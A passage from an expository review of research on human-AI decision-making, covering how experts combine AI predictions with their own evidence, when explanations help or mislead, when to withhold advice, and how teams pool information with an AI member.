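which is 75% in this example. An ideal decision-maker would do best with both reports in every row, so the case for leaving the doctor out depends entirely on her mistake.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because a better AI draws more facts from the same pool, and the human knows a fixed share of that pool. This depends on the AI drawing its facts at random. If an AI learned first from what doctors write down, as the sepsis model may have done, the overlap would start high and might fall later. New sensors or changes in how doctors work would also alter the overlap.

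They also conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But in their model, an AI can improve only until it has used all the facts it can reach. If a doctor learns most of what she knows at the bedside and the AI has no access to that knowledge, it may run out of facts before it does better without her. The paper contains no data, and nobody has yet measured overlap across real tasks in the way the model requires.

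### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

The best evidence that experts neglect overlap comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists, recruited through companies that provide remote readings, assessed chest X-rays from past patients. Besides the X-ray, the researchers showed them an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the AI had used.

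Some radiologists assessed the same patient under all four arrangements, at least two weeks apart to make them less likely to remember the case. This let the researchers compare a radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI. They measured accuracy as agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

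The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance, even though they moved their probability estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve performance, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

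Agarwal and colleagues find that two errors together best explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray themselves. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who gives good independent advice too little weight still gains something from it. Ignoring the overlap between the advice and what they already know can leave them worse off than having no advice.

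*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, April 2025, revised August 2026) reports how much weight radiologists gave their own signal and the AI's, as estimated in an earlier version of the radiology study. On the scale of log odds, they gave their own signal a weight of 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, whereas an ideal decision-maker would give independent signals a weight of 1 each.

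With these weights, the two errors can partly cancel. In the X-ray example, where both readings are 80% and rest on the same evidence, the radiologist would end up at 83%, close to the correct 80%. If training persuaded her to give the AI full weight but didn't teach her to account for overlapping evidence, she would end up at 93% and treat a patient she should have left alone. Encouraging experts to trust an accurate AI more can therefore make their decisions worse.

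The researchers then calculated who should handle which cases, based on accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Giving the radiologist the AI's predictions was rarely best, but it would be best for many more patients if radiologists combined the information correctly. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since called for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists, in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

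### Automation, assistance or a division of cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested such divisions directly, on a task where automation raises fewer objections. Americans recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance at a larger prize. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. It had no web access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities.

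In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used the answers to estimate a function $V(x)$, the chance that a person is right after seeing an AI probability of $x$. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide the cases where

$$V(x) < \max(x,\,1-x)$$

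and people should decide the rest. The method doesn't require a theory of why people go wrong. It does assume that their accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which would fail if their evidence overlapped heavily with the AI's. On this task the two were only weakly correlated.

People with the AI's help were right 73.5% of the time and the AI was right 73.3%, but each did better on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people with its help were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

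In the second stage, new participants judged statements under five arrangements. Accuracy in the table covers all statements, including any that the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities | 72.5% |
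| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest with its help | 74.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first stage. Dividing the cases between people and the AI was better than leaving them all to either one. But once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest made no clear difference, because those probabilities were close to 50% and so contained little information. When people had to make every decision, assistance still improved results by 3.5 percentage points.

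The people in this experiment also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave the AI's signal a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and someone's own evidence gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the AI's independent evidence gives it an 80% chance.

| Who combines the evidence | Weight on own signal | Weight on the AI's | Resulting belief |
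|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Radiologists' weights | 0.87 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Fact-checkers' weights | 1.6 | 0.8 | 44% |

Either set of weights would lead a person to wrongly overrule the AI. The radiologists' weights suggest they distrusted the AI, whereas the fact-checkers were overconfident in themselves. Of the statements the fact-checkers called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI would add 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so they can't establish this explanation.

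"Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" describe what people do with advice, and each can have several causes. The doctor who reached 94% relied too much on the AI even though she judged its accuracy correctly. The same person can also do both, following the AI too little when it is confident and too much when it only repeats what she has seen.

### When people make less effort

Advice can also change how much evidence people gather. When the fact-checkers saw the AI's probability, they reported consulting an outside source for 63% of statements, compared with 69% without it, and their average time per statement fell from about 48 to 45 seconds. They spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%.

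Some of this is sensible, because there is less to gain by checking a statement that is almost certainly true. Overall, it did little harm to the quality of people's own evidence. The clearest effect was on statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, where people's own evidence would have led them to the right answer about 3 percentage points less often.

In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, people put in nearly 40% less effort when the AI's assessments were more precise, and they did better overall with a less precise AI. To decide whether to show people everything the AI can provide, a designer therefore has to measure, for each task, how much less they look for themselves.

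### What a stronger model changes

Because $V(x)$ describes how people respond to any probability, the fact-checking researchers could estimate results for a newer AI without running another experiment. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements. With web search, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, they would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time. The best division of cases between people and Sol gave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and had an estimated accuracy of 86.7%.

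People would therefore still decide about one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The estimate assumes that they would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, but they might trust a better model more. The labels are also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels.

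### Mistaken beliefs about how the AI was trained

A person can also combine the evidence perfectly and still make a bad decision because she has a false belief about the AI. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who received little treatment, a stronger treatment might help, but if they received the strongest treatment available, it may be kinder to offer only palliative care. A doctor who is wrong about how those patients were treated could therefore make the wrong choice even though the prediction is accurate.

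The model of the decision-maker has two steps. First, she treats the prediction as evidence about the patients in the training data and about how well the treatment works, and updates her beliefs. Then she uses the updated beliefs to choose a treatment.

A simplified version with numbers based on their simulations shows how this can go wrong. Suppose patients live 4 months without a drug, and each unit of it adds one month. Past patients received 12 units on average, so the model predicts 16 months. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units, and the higher dose is worthwhile only if it adds more than 5 months. She starts with the correct belief that each unit adds a month, so without the model she would choose 20 units, and the patient would live 24 months.

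But suppose she wrongly believes that past patients received 30 units. The prediction of 16 months then seems low for that dose, and she concludes that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. At that rate, the higher dose would add only 4 months, so she gives 10 units and the patient lives for 14 months. The model's prediction was right, and her reasoning was sound given what she believed.

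In the full simulations, the decision-maker is uncertain about the past doses and the drug's effect, and revises both beliefs. Nyberg and colleagues found that a single wrong belief about past treatment could make outcomes worse than having no model. But when the only wrong belief was about the drug's effect, the model's prediction corrected it and improved outcomes.

These are simulations of ideal reasoners, each of whom sees one prediction. A real doctor who knows a drug from clinical trials is unlikely to change her mind about it because of one patient's prognosis. But the cancer example doesn't depend on such a change, and it is probably the more common danger. Better calibration wouldn't help in either case, because calibration measures how well predictions match outcomes under past treatment, and the doctor needs to know what would happen under a different treatment.

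### Knowing where the AI goes wrong

People who use an AI regularly form beliefs about which cases it gets right, known as a mental model of its errors. These beliefs can be more useful than knowing the AI's average accuracy, but they can go out of date. Suppose 80% of a doctor's patients are adults and 20% are children. The AI is right about 95% of the adults but only 40% of the children, so it is right 84% of the time overall. The doctor has learned to follow it for adults and to decide for herself about children, where she is right 80% of the time. Together they are right about 92% of patients.

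An update then changes the AI's accuracy to 90% for adults and 95% for children, which raises its overall accuracy from 84% to 91%. But if she keeps her old habits, the team's accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, because she still follows the AI for adults, where it has become less accurate, and overrules it for children, where it has improved. Even if she learned to follow it for every patient, she would only reach 91%. An update that raised its accuracy for children to 60% and didn't change its accuracy for adults would bring the AI to only 88% overall, but would keep the team at 92%. Researchers call an update compatible if the new version is still right in the cases where the old one was right, since people have learned to follow it in those cases.

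According to Amin and colleagues, a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues found that updates that improve an AI's predictions can make the human-AI team perform worse by increasing over-reliance. It is less clear how often this happens with systems in use. Someone who sees the outcomes will eventually notice a change, but a doctor who rarely learns whether the AI was right may keep using it the same way for years.

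The radiologists may have had a poor mental model of the AI too. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the AI's predictions. These explanations would look the same in the data, but better information about the AI would help only if the problem was wrong beliefs.

### When the person's confidence drifts towards the AI's

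An accurate mental model of the AI is of limited use to people who misjudge their own reliability. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted others' incomes and stated their confidence in each prediction. They judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and then 40 more alone. Their confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and the change persisted when they returned to working alone. Psychologists have found a similar effect in groups of people, whose confidence becomes more alike even when some members are more accurate than others.

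Li and colleagues call this change in a person's own confidence "confidence alignment". It is different from the alignment property that makes monotone rules safe.

The drift matters because a person's confidence is often the only sign of when her judgement is better than the AI's. If the doctor in the running example came to match the AI's confidence in every case, she could no longer tell her good answers from her guesses, and the best her team could do would fall from 85% to 80%.

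It may be reasonable for people to shift their confidence somewhat towards the AI's. The fact-checkers were slightly more accurate on statements where the AI was confident, even when they couldn't see its probability, so an AI's confidence can indicate that a case is easy. This doesn't justify a shift that persists when people judge new cases without the AI, but such a shift can help people who were overconfident to begin with, as it did the novices who practised on blood cells with a cautious AI.

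### What a better display can fix

A display can supply a fact that the person lacks. If the doctor knew that the AI had used only the X-ray she had already read, she could avoid counting that evidence twice. Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's output from what the user already has. A note on how past patients were treated would correct the false belief in the cancer example, and under recent reporting guidelines, developers of clinical models should provide this information. After an update, users need to know on which kinds of case the AI's accuracy has changed, because they can't work out from a higher average where to change their habits.

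More detail about the AI's confidence may help much less. The fact-checkers were as accurate when they saw one of three probabilities as when they saw the AI's exact probability. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement, and information about the AI doesn't address that.

Feedback may help correct overconfidence. It reduced the drift in people's confidence in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the fact-checkers' accuracy barely changed with practice, even though they saw the right answer after every statement. Thirty or forty cases may be too few to learn from, or people may need a summary of their record, such as how often they were wrong when they felt certain. Nyberg and colleagues propose finding harmful beliefs before a system goes into use. They would ask future users what they believe about the training data, simulate their decisions, and train those whose simulated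 results get worse. This would work only if real users update their beliefs roughly as the simulation assumes, which nobody has tested.

Dividing the cases between people and the AI doesn't require people to change how they reason, and in the fact-checking experiment it achieved nearly as much as better reasoning could have. The best division was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a statistical rule that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities. The organisation has to accept that software will decide some cases alone, and keep checking that the AI's confidence remains calibrated. It also loses whatever people would have noticed in those cases. That loss reduced accuracy only slightly in fact-checking, but it could matter more in a hospital, where the clinical history improved radiologists' judgements but wasn't available to the AI.

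## What the human needs to be told

In the running example, seeing the AI's answer can raise the doctor's accuracy by 15 points on average, and the whole gain comes from the half of her cases in which she is guessing. In those cases, the answer raises her chance of being right from 50% to 80%. When she is sure, the AI's answer doesn't make her more accurate, because it isn't reliable enough to change her best answer. Suppose she is 90% confident that a patient is healthy and the AI's answer is that he is sick. The odds that he is healthy fall from 9:1 to 9:4, so "healthy" is still her best answer.

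She therefore needs the AI's answer only when she is guessing, because only then could it change which action is best for her. She needs it even if it turns out to confirm her guess, because nobody can know that in advance.

People often ask for information that they don't need in this sense. A doctor may want one more blood test although she would treat the patient whatever the result. She may also like an explanation that changes none of her decisions. People only sometimes need a description of how the model works. Learning that the AI used only the X-ray she has already read could reverse the doctor's decision, as in the pneumonia example, but a list of the pixels that most influenced the answer may not change it.

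### Information that costs time

Extra information can hurt a human decision-maker, unlike an ideal one, because it takes time to read. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first published in 1995) describes software for NASA's Mission Control that takes this reading time into account. Engineers there watched dozens of readings from the Space Shuttle's engines. If a fault appeared during a burn, continuing could destroy the Shuttle and stopping early could force it to ditch in the ocean, so a slow decision could be as bad as a wrong one.

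The software has all the sensor data and has to choose what to put on the screen. It finds the best action for someone who sees only the current display, $E$, and the best action for someone who also sees a further reading, $e$. It then compares the expected payoffs ($EU$) of the two actions, using everything it has and allowing for the time $t$ that each display takes to read:

$$\text{net value of showing } e = EU(a_{E+e},\, t_{E+e}) - EU(a_E,\, t_E)$$

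If the extra reading doesn't change the action, it only adds delay. In the running example, suppose that reading the AI's answer holds up other patients, and that each delay is as bad as losing 20 points of accuracy on a case. Showing the answer every time would lose 5 points on average, because accuracy would rise by 15 points but the delay would cancel out 20. Showing it only when the doctor is guessing would gain a net 10 points in half of the cases, or 5 on average.

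A reading can also do harm even if it takes no time to read. Suppose a sensor reports low fuel pressure, but other data show that the sensor is broken. An engineer who sees only the low reading will stop a burn that should continue. The rule that a signal's value is never negative still holds, because it applies to the average over all the readings a signal might give. But here the software already has the reading, along with evidence that the engineer hasn't seen.

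Horvitz and Barry also allowed for people who don't interpret data as an expert would. They asked trainers to take the expert model of the engines and remove the distinctions that trainees hadn't yet learned, which gave a model of what a trainee would believe after seeing each display. A reading might be worth showing to a trainee but not to an expert. For live missions, where only experts made the decisions, they preferred the simpler version without a model of the user. The engineers were enthusiastic, but the paper gives no figures on whether their decisions improved.

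### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same test to explanations of an AI's output. Let $X$ be the features of a case, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation that a program computes from the two. For an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction, the explanation is worth nothing:

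$$R(X,\hat{Y},Z) = R(X,\hat{Y})$$

If the human has every feature the model used, even the prediction adds nothing she couldn't have worked out herself. Anyone who offers explanations is therefore assuming that people miss some of what the features indicate. This is usually a safe assumption, since a doctor may overlook a faint shadow on a scan until something draws her attention to it, or may not have read the old test result that an explanation mentions.

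Before testing an explanation, researchers can estimate how much the features would add to decisions people made without it, just as they estimate what an AI's predictions would add. If the features would add little, an explanation can give people little new information.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two experiments this way. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and no explanation raised accuracy by more than about 1 point. These explanations contained little that people had missed in their own judgements.

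However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit of the real highlights may have come from leading people to follow the more accurate AI more often.

### Comparing the forms of support

AI systems can support a decision in several ways, each of which suits a different need.

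| Form of support | What she can find out from it |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | What to do when she has no view of her own |
| A probability | Whether the chance is high enough for her to act, and how far to revise her own view |
| Highlighted features | What she may have overlooked in this case |
| A contrast with her likely answer | Why the choice she would usually make is wrong here |
| Evidence for and against each option | How strong the case is for the option she favours |
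| Advice after she has judged | Whether there is a reason to change her answer |

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested several of these with 1,626 people, about 100 in each condition. The researchers chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the earlier studies that had found explanations help, the AI was much better than the people, who never outperformed it. Participants judged 50 beer or book reviews, or answered 20 questions from the American law-school admission test, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

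On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its probability were right 89% of the time, better than either alone (complementarity). Also highlighting the AI's most influential words made no significant difference, with people right 88% of the time. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks, and explanations written by an expert did no better. Participants needed to know when to doubt the AI, and the probability seems to have met most of that need. But nobody saw a recommendation without a probability, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each.

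Some participants saw evidence for the two most likely answers instead of only for the one the AI recommended. This made no significant difference to accuracy on any task. In another version, the evidence for the second answer appeared only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but they didn't become more accurate, since doubting the AI helps only people who can find the right answer themselves.

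*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a more thorough change, in which the AI need not recommend anything. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the AI supplies the evidence for and against it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system on a standard measure called the weight of evidence. For a finding $e$ and a hypothesis $h$, the weight is

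$$\log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In their experiments, people decided more accurately with this evidence than with a recommendation and relied on the AI less, though they also ignored it slightly more often when it could have helped. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, found that evidence for and against didn't improve decisions. Everyone who received it took longer, and many looked at it only superficially. Evidence without a conclusion leaves more work to the person, so it probably suits people who have the time and skill to weigh it.

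A contrast requires less reading, because it covers only the points on which two options differ. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One was a 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A model fitted to other people's unaided answers predicted that most people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation mentioned only flexibility, because that was where pilates was better than resistance training.

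Each participant made 5 choices alone, 14 with one form of support, and 5 more alone.

| Support during the middle 14 choices | Right answers afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown afterwards | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw the ordinary explanation. But while they had the AI's help, they were no more accurate (56% against 58%) and accepted its wrong recommendations just as often (58% in both groups). The AI alone was right 71% of the time, so neither group came close to complementarity. The contrast may have rarely been able to expose errors, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative it was compared with was worse. The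 contrast met people's need to understand the task well enough to decide the next case alone, which the other measures in this section leave out.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Bansal and colleagues found that on two of their three tasks, explaining the AI's recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale because they usually justify their answers fluently without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional model. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

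| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Had a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so a wrong answer tended to match what participants already believed. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people feel less need for more information, even when the answer was wrong and they still needed it. After a wrong answer without an explanation, about two thirds of participants had something more to ask, but with an explanation only about a quarter did.

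Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. With half of the answers wrong, people who saw only sources were right 53% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw only explanations. But if Theta were right 90% of the time and people responded to it in the same way, they would be right 72% of the time with only explanations and 69% with only sources. Making people more willing to accept answers raises average accuracy when most answers are right, so it does harm mainly in the rare cases where an error is serious.

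*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets someone verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, but there is no similar check for a prediction that a borrower will default. Kim and colleagues' results partly support this view. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted the wrong answer less often when the explanation contained a contradiction, which they could spot without looking anything up.

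People are also less likely to check an answer when checking takes more effort. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case out of five, and a wrong decision is as bad for a doctor as losing 20 minutes of her time. A check that catches every error is then worth 4 minutes. If she can only check by repeating a 10-minute diagnosis, she does better to accept the answer. If an explanation points to a mark on the scan that she can confirm in one minute, she does better to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments that fit this account. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the task was hard to do alone. People accepted more wrong answers when the explanations were harder to understand, and fewer when they could earn a larger bonus for being right. People who seem to trust an AI blindly may therefore be acting partly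 on a judgment that checking isn't worth the effort.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that explanations can help in ways other than verification. A note that the model is unreliable for a certain kind of patient may rightly lead a doctor to rely on her own examination, even though it doesn't verify anything about the patient in front of her. This is a good counterexample, but such a note wouldn't help the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who knew too little about the questions to do well without the AI.

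### Withholding and delaying advice

A doctor who is already sure of her answer might do worse after seeing the AI's, although an ideal decision-maker would not. In 100 cases where she is sure, she and the AI disagree about 26 patients, and she is right about 18 of them. If she switches to the AI's answer in half of these disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Withholding the AI's answer would prevent this loss and save her time.

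*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents a system that advises people only when the advice is likely to help them. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than when advice always appeared. *AI Recommendations*, a press release on AlphaGalileo, describes a later system from a group at Harvard that chooses case by case whether to give a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It takes into account the AI's confidence, the person's skill and how much she enjoys analytical thinking. In two experiments, 316 and 964 people again chose exercises for fictional patients. Those who used a version of the system trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation, and in many cases they outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

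When to withhold advice depends on the goal. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a system of the same kind that withheld help more often when its designers trained it for accurate decisions than when they trained it to help people learn. Someone who is likely to be right without advice may still learn something from it that helps with a later case.

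Withholding advice also requires estimating how sure the person is, and errors in that estimate can lead to bad decisions. If a system never showed the doctor advice when she was sure, it would hide even the warnings strong enough to outweigh her confident "no", so the decision to withhold has to depend on the AI's confidence as well as hers.

A simpler method is to show the advice after she has made her own judgement. This records her first answer before the AI can influence it. Earlier studies found that it also makes people less likely to accept wrong advice, but Buçinca and colleagues did not find this when the AI contrasted its recommendation with the participant's own choice. Participants accepted 59% of wrong recommendations, about as many as in the other groups. The researchers suggest that a direct argument against someone's choice is especially persuasive. These participants also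 felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the contrast before deciding.

Commenting on a plan before it is final may be a better compromise. In an experiment in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), people chose investment funds to suit an investor's profile. One AI tool recommended funds. Another asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have missed. With the comments, people reached slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but they found the recommendations a better source of new ideas. Preferences were evenly split between the two tools. The results are consistent with the idea that people need to know the gaps in their plan if they have one, and need somewhere to start if they don't.

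### Asking people what they need

Designers often begin by asking future users what they need. When Zhang and co-workers interviewed professional pilots about bringing AI into the cockpit, the pilots mainly worried that an AI unable to handle complex situations would become a burden when they were already busy. Transparency concerned them less. In a follow-up study, pilots rejected both trusting the AI blindly and reviewing every recommendation it made.

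This led to a tool for deciding where to divert a flight. It continuously gathered the relevant information in one table and highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, but didn't recommend one. Pilots accepted it more readily than recommendations, relied less on wrong outputs and took about as long to decide. They were faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation, because the table had already given them the information they needed to judge the recommendation. The interviews had identified a demand on pilots' attention that an analysis of past decisions would probably have missed, since accident and flight records don't show how much attention a pilot has to spare.

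Clinicians' stated wishes can also reflect a real need. Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, found that clinicians would like an AI to explain how its suggestion differs from the existing standard of care. A doctor already knows the standard treatment, but learning why this patient is an exception could change her decision.

Surveys can cover more kinds of information than interviews, but they may measure something other than what people need to be told. In *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams*, Schelble and colleagues asked people to imagine working with an AI teammate that shared information to explain itself, help teammates with their work, keep them aware of the situation or add to the team's memory. Sharing information for awareness and memory most strongly affected how people felt about the AI and how well they expected the team to think together.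 Much of this effect came through liking and trusting the AI. The participants made no decisions with the AI, so the survey shows what people expect to value in a teammate, and an AI could score well by being pleasant.

Even when people make decisions with an AI, how much they like its help can differ from how much they benefit. On the beer reviews, 70% of Bansal and colleagues' participants found the AI useful when it gave explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate. In the exercise experiment, how competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned, and those who felt closer to the AI accepted more of its wrong recommendations.

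People also can't ask for a fact if they don't know that it exists or that they have overlooked it. In another study that Zhang and Reicherts describe, a chatbot asked experienced investors about their plans, and the investors began to consider points they had neglected. An interview beforehand might not have revealed those points, because the investors didn't know they were missing them. A designer can look for such gaps by comparing people's past decisions with the information they had, and can ask them how much time they have and which actions are open to them.

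## Exchanging information in conversation

A person working with a language model can ask it for facts she is missing, and it can do the same, so its designer doesn't have to decide in advance everything she will see. But each has to judge what information the other lacks. A doctor, for example, has to ask the model which test results it has taken into account, and has to mention a patient's remark at the bedside for the model to consider it.

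Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in a group knows some of the same facts, each member also knows some that the others don't, and the best option becomes apparent only when they pool what they know. Suppose a doctor and an AI have to choose between treatments A and B, and every point in favour of either treatment counts equally.

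| Who has the facts | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 4 | 3 |
| The AI | The same 4 | 3 different ones |
| Both together | 4 | 6 |

She and the AI each have four points for A and three for B, but their combined information has six points for B and four for A. If they compare only their recommendations, they will agree on A. She may take their agreement as confirmation, which would be correlation neglect again, because both recommendations rest on the same four points. She needs to hear two of the AI's points for B before B comes out ahead, since one only brings her to a tie.

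Groups of people often fail at such tasks. They tend to settle on an option that members preferred at the start, and they spend more time discussing facts that everyone already has, partly because others can confirm them. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) proposes that an AI could help by inferring what each teammate knows. It could then share facts that a teammate probably lacks, and encourage teammates to share facts that probably only they have. In the example, once the doctor has listed her reasons, the AI could infer that its own three points for B are new to her.

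### An AI as a member of the team

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave a hidden-profile task to 215 students in 81 teams. Each team chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member learned only six attributes per candidate. These were three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others, so the best candidate looked worst.

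Some teams also had a chatbot called Alex, built on GPT-3.5. In one condition it had all the facts, and in the other it replaced the third member and had only that member's share. The researchers didn't tell the teams how much information Alex had.

| | People only | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| People per team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the unshared facts that people mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
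| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |

An AI with all the facts more than doubled the success rate. Teams whose AI had only some of the facts were about as accurate as people without an AI, and barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. These teams discussed more of the unshared facts, but they mostly chose a candidate that one of their members had favoured from the start. All eight teams that chose correctly had a member who already preferred the best candidate.

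Zercher and colleagues attribute the failure largely to mistrust. When Alex had only some of the facts, nobody else could confirm the ones that only it had. Participants trusted it less and questioned its answers more, and 41% of teams accepted its recommendation, compared with 79% when it had all the facts. The teams that rejected the less informed Alex's recommendation were right to do so, because it was recommending a wrong candidate. But they made too little use of its facts, which they needed even though Alex had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Information also flowed mostly from Alex to the participants. In both conditions, telling Alex what they knew was one of the two least common ways they used it.

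The fully informed AI didn't need the people's information, so a team could choose correctly just by accepting its recommendation. This makes its success less encouraging than it looks. The condition with a partly informed AI is closer to a doctor's situation, but those teams had only two people, and newer models might have handled the conversation better.

### When members of the public consult a model

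When a patient consults a language model, the patient knows the symptoms and the model has the medical knowledge, which makes the consultation a naturally occurring hidden-profile task. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), an Oxford-led trial, tested how well people and models combine this information.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home and decided what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use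 one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and trusted health sites. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

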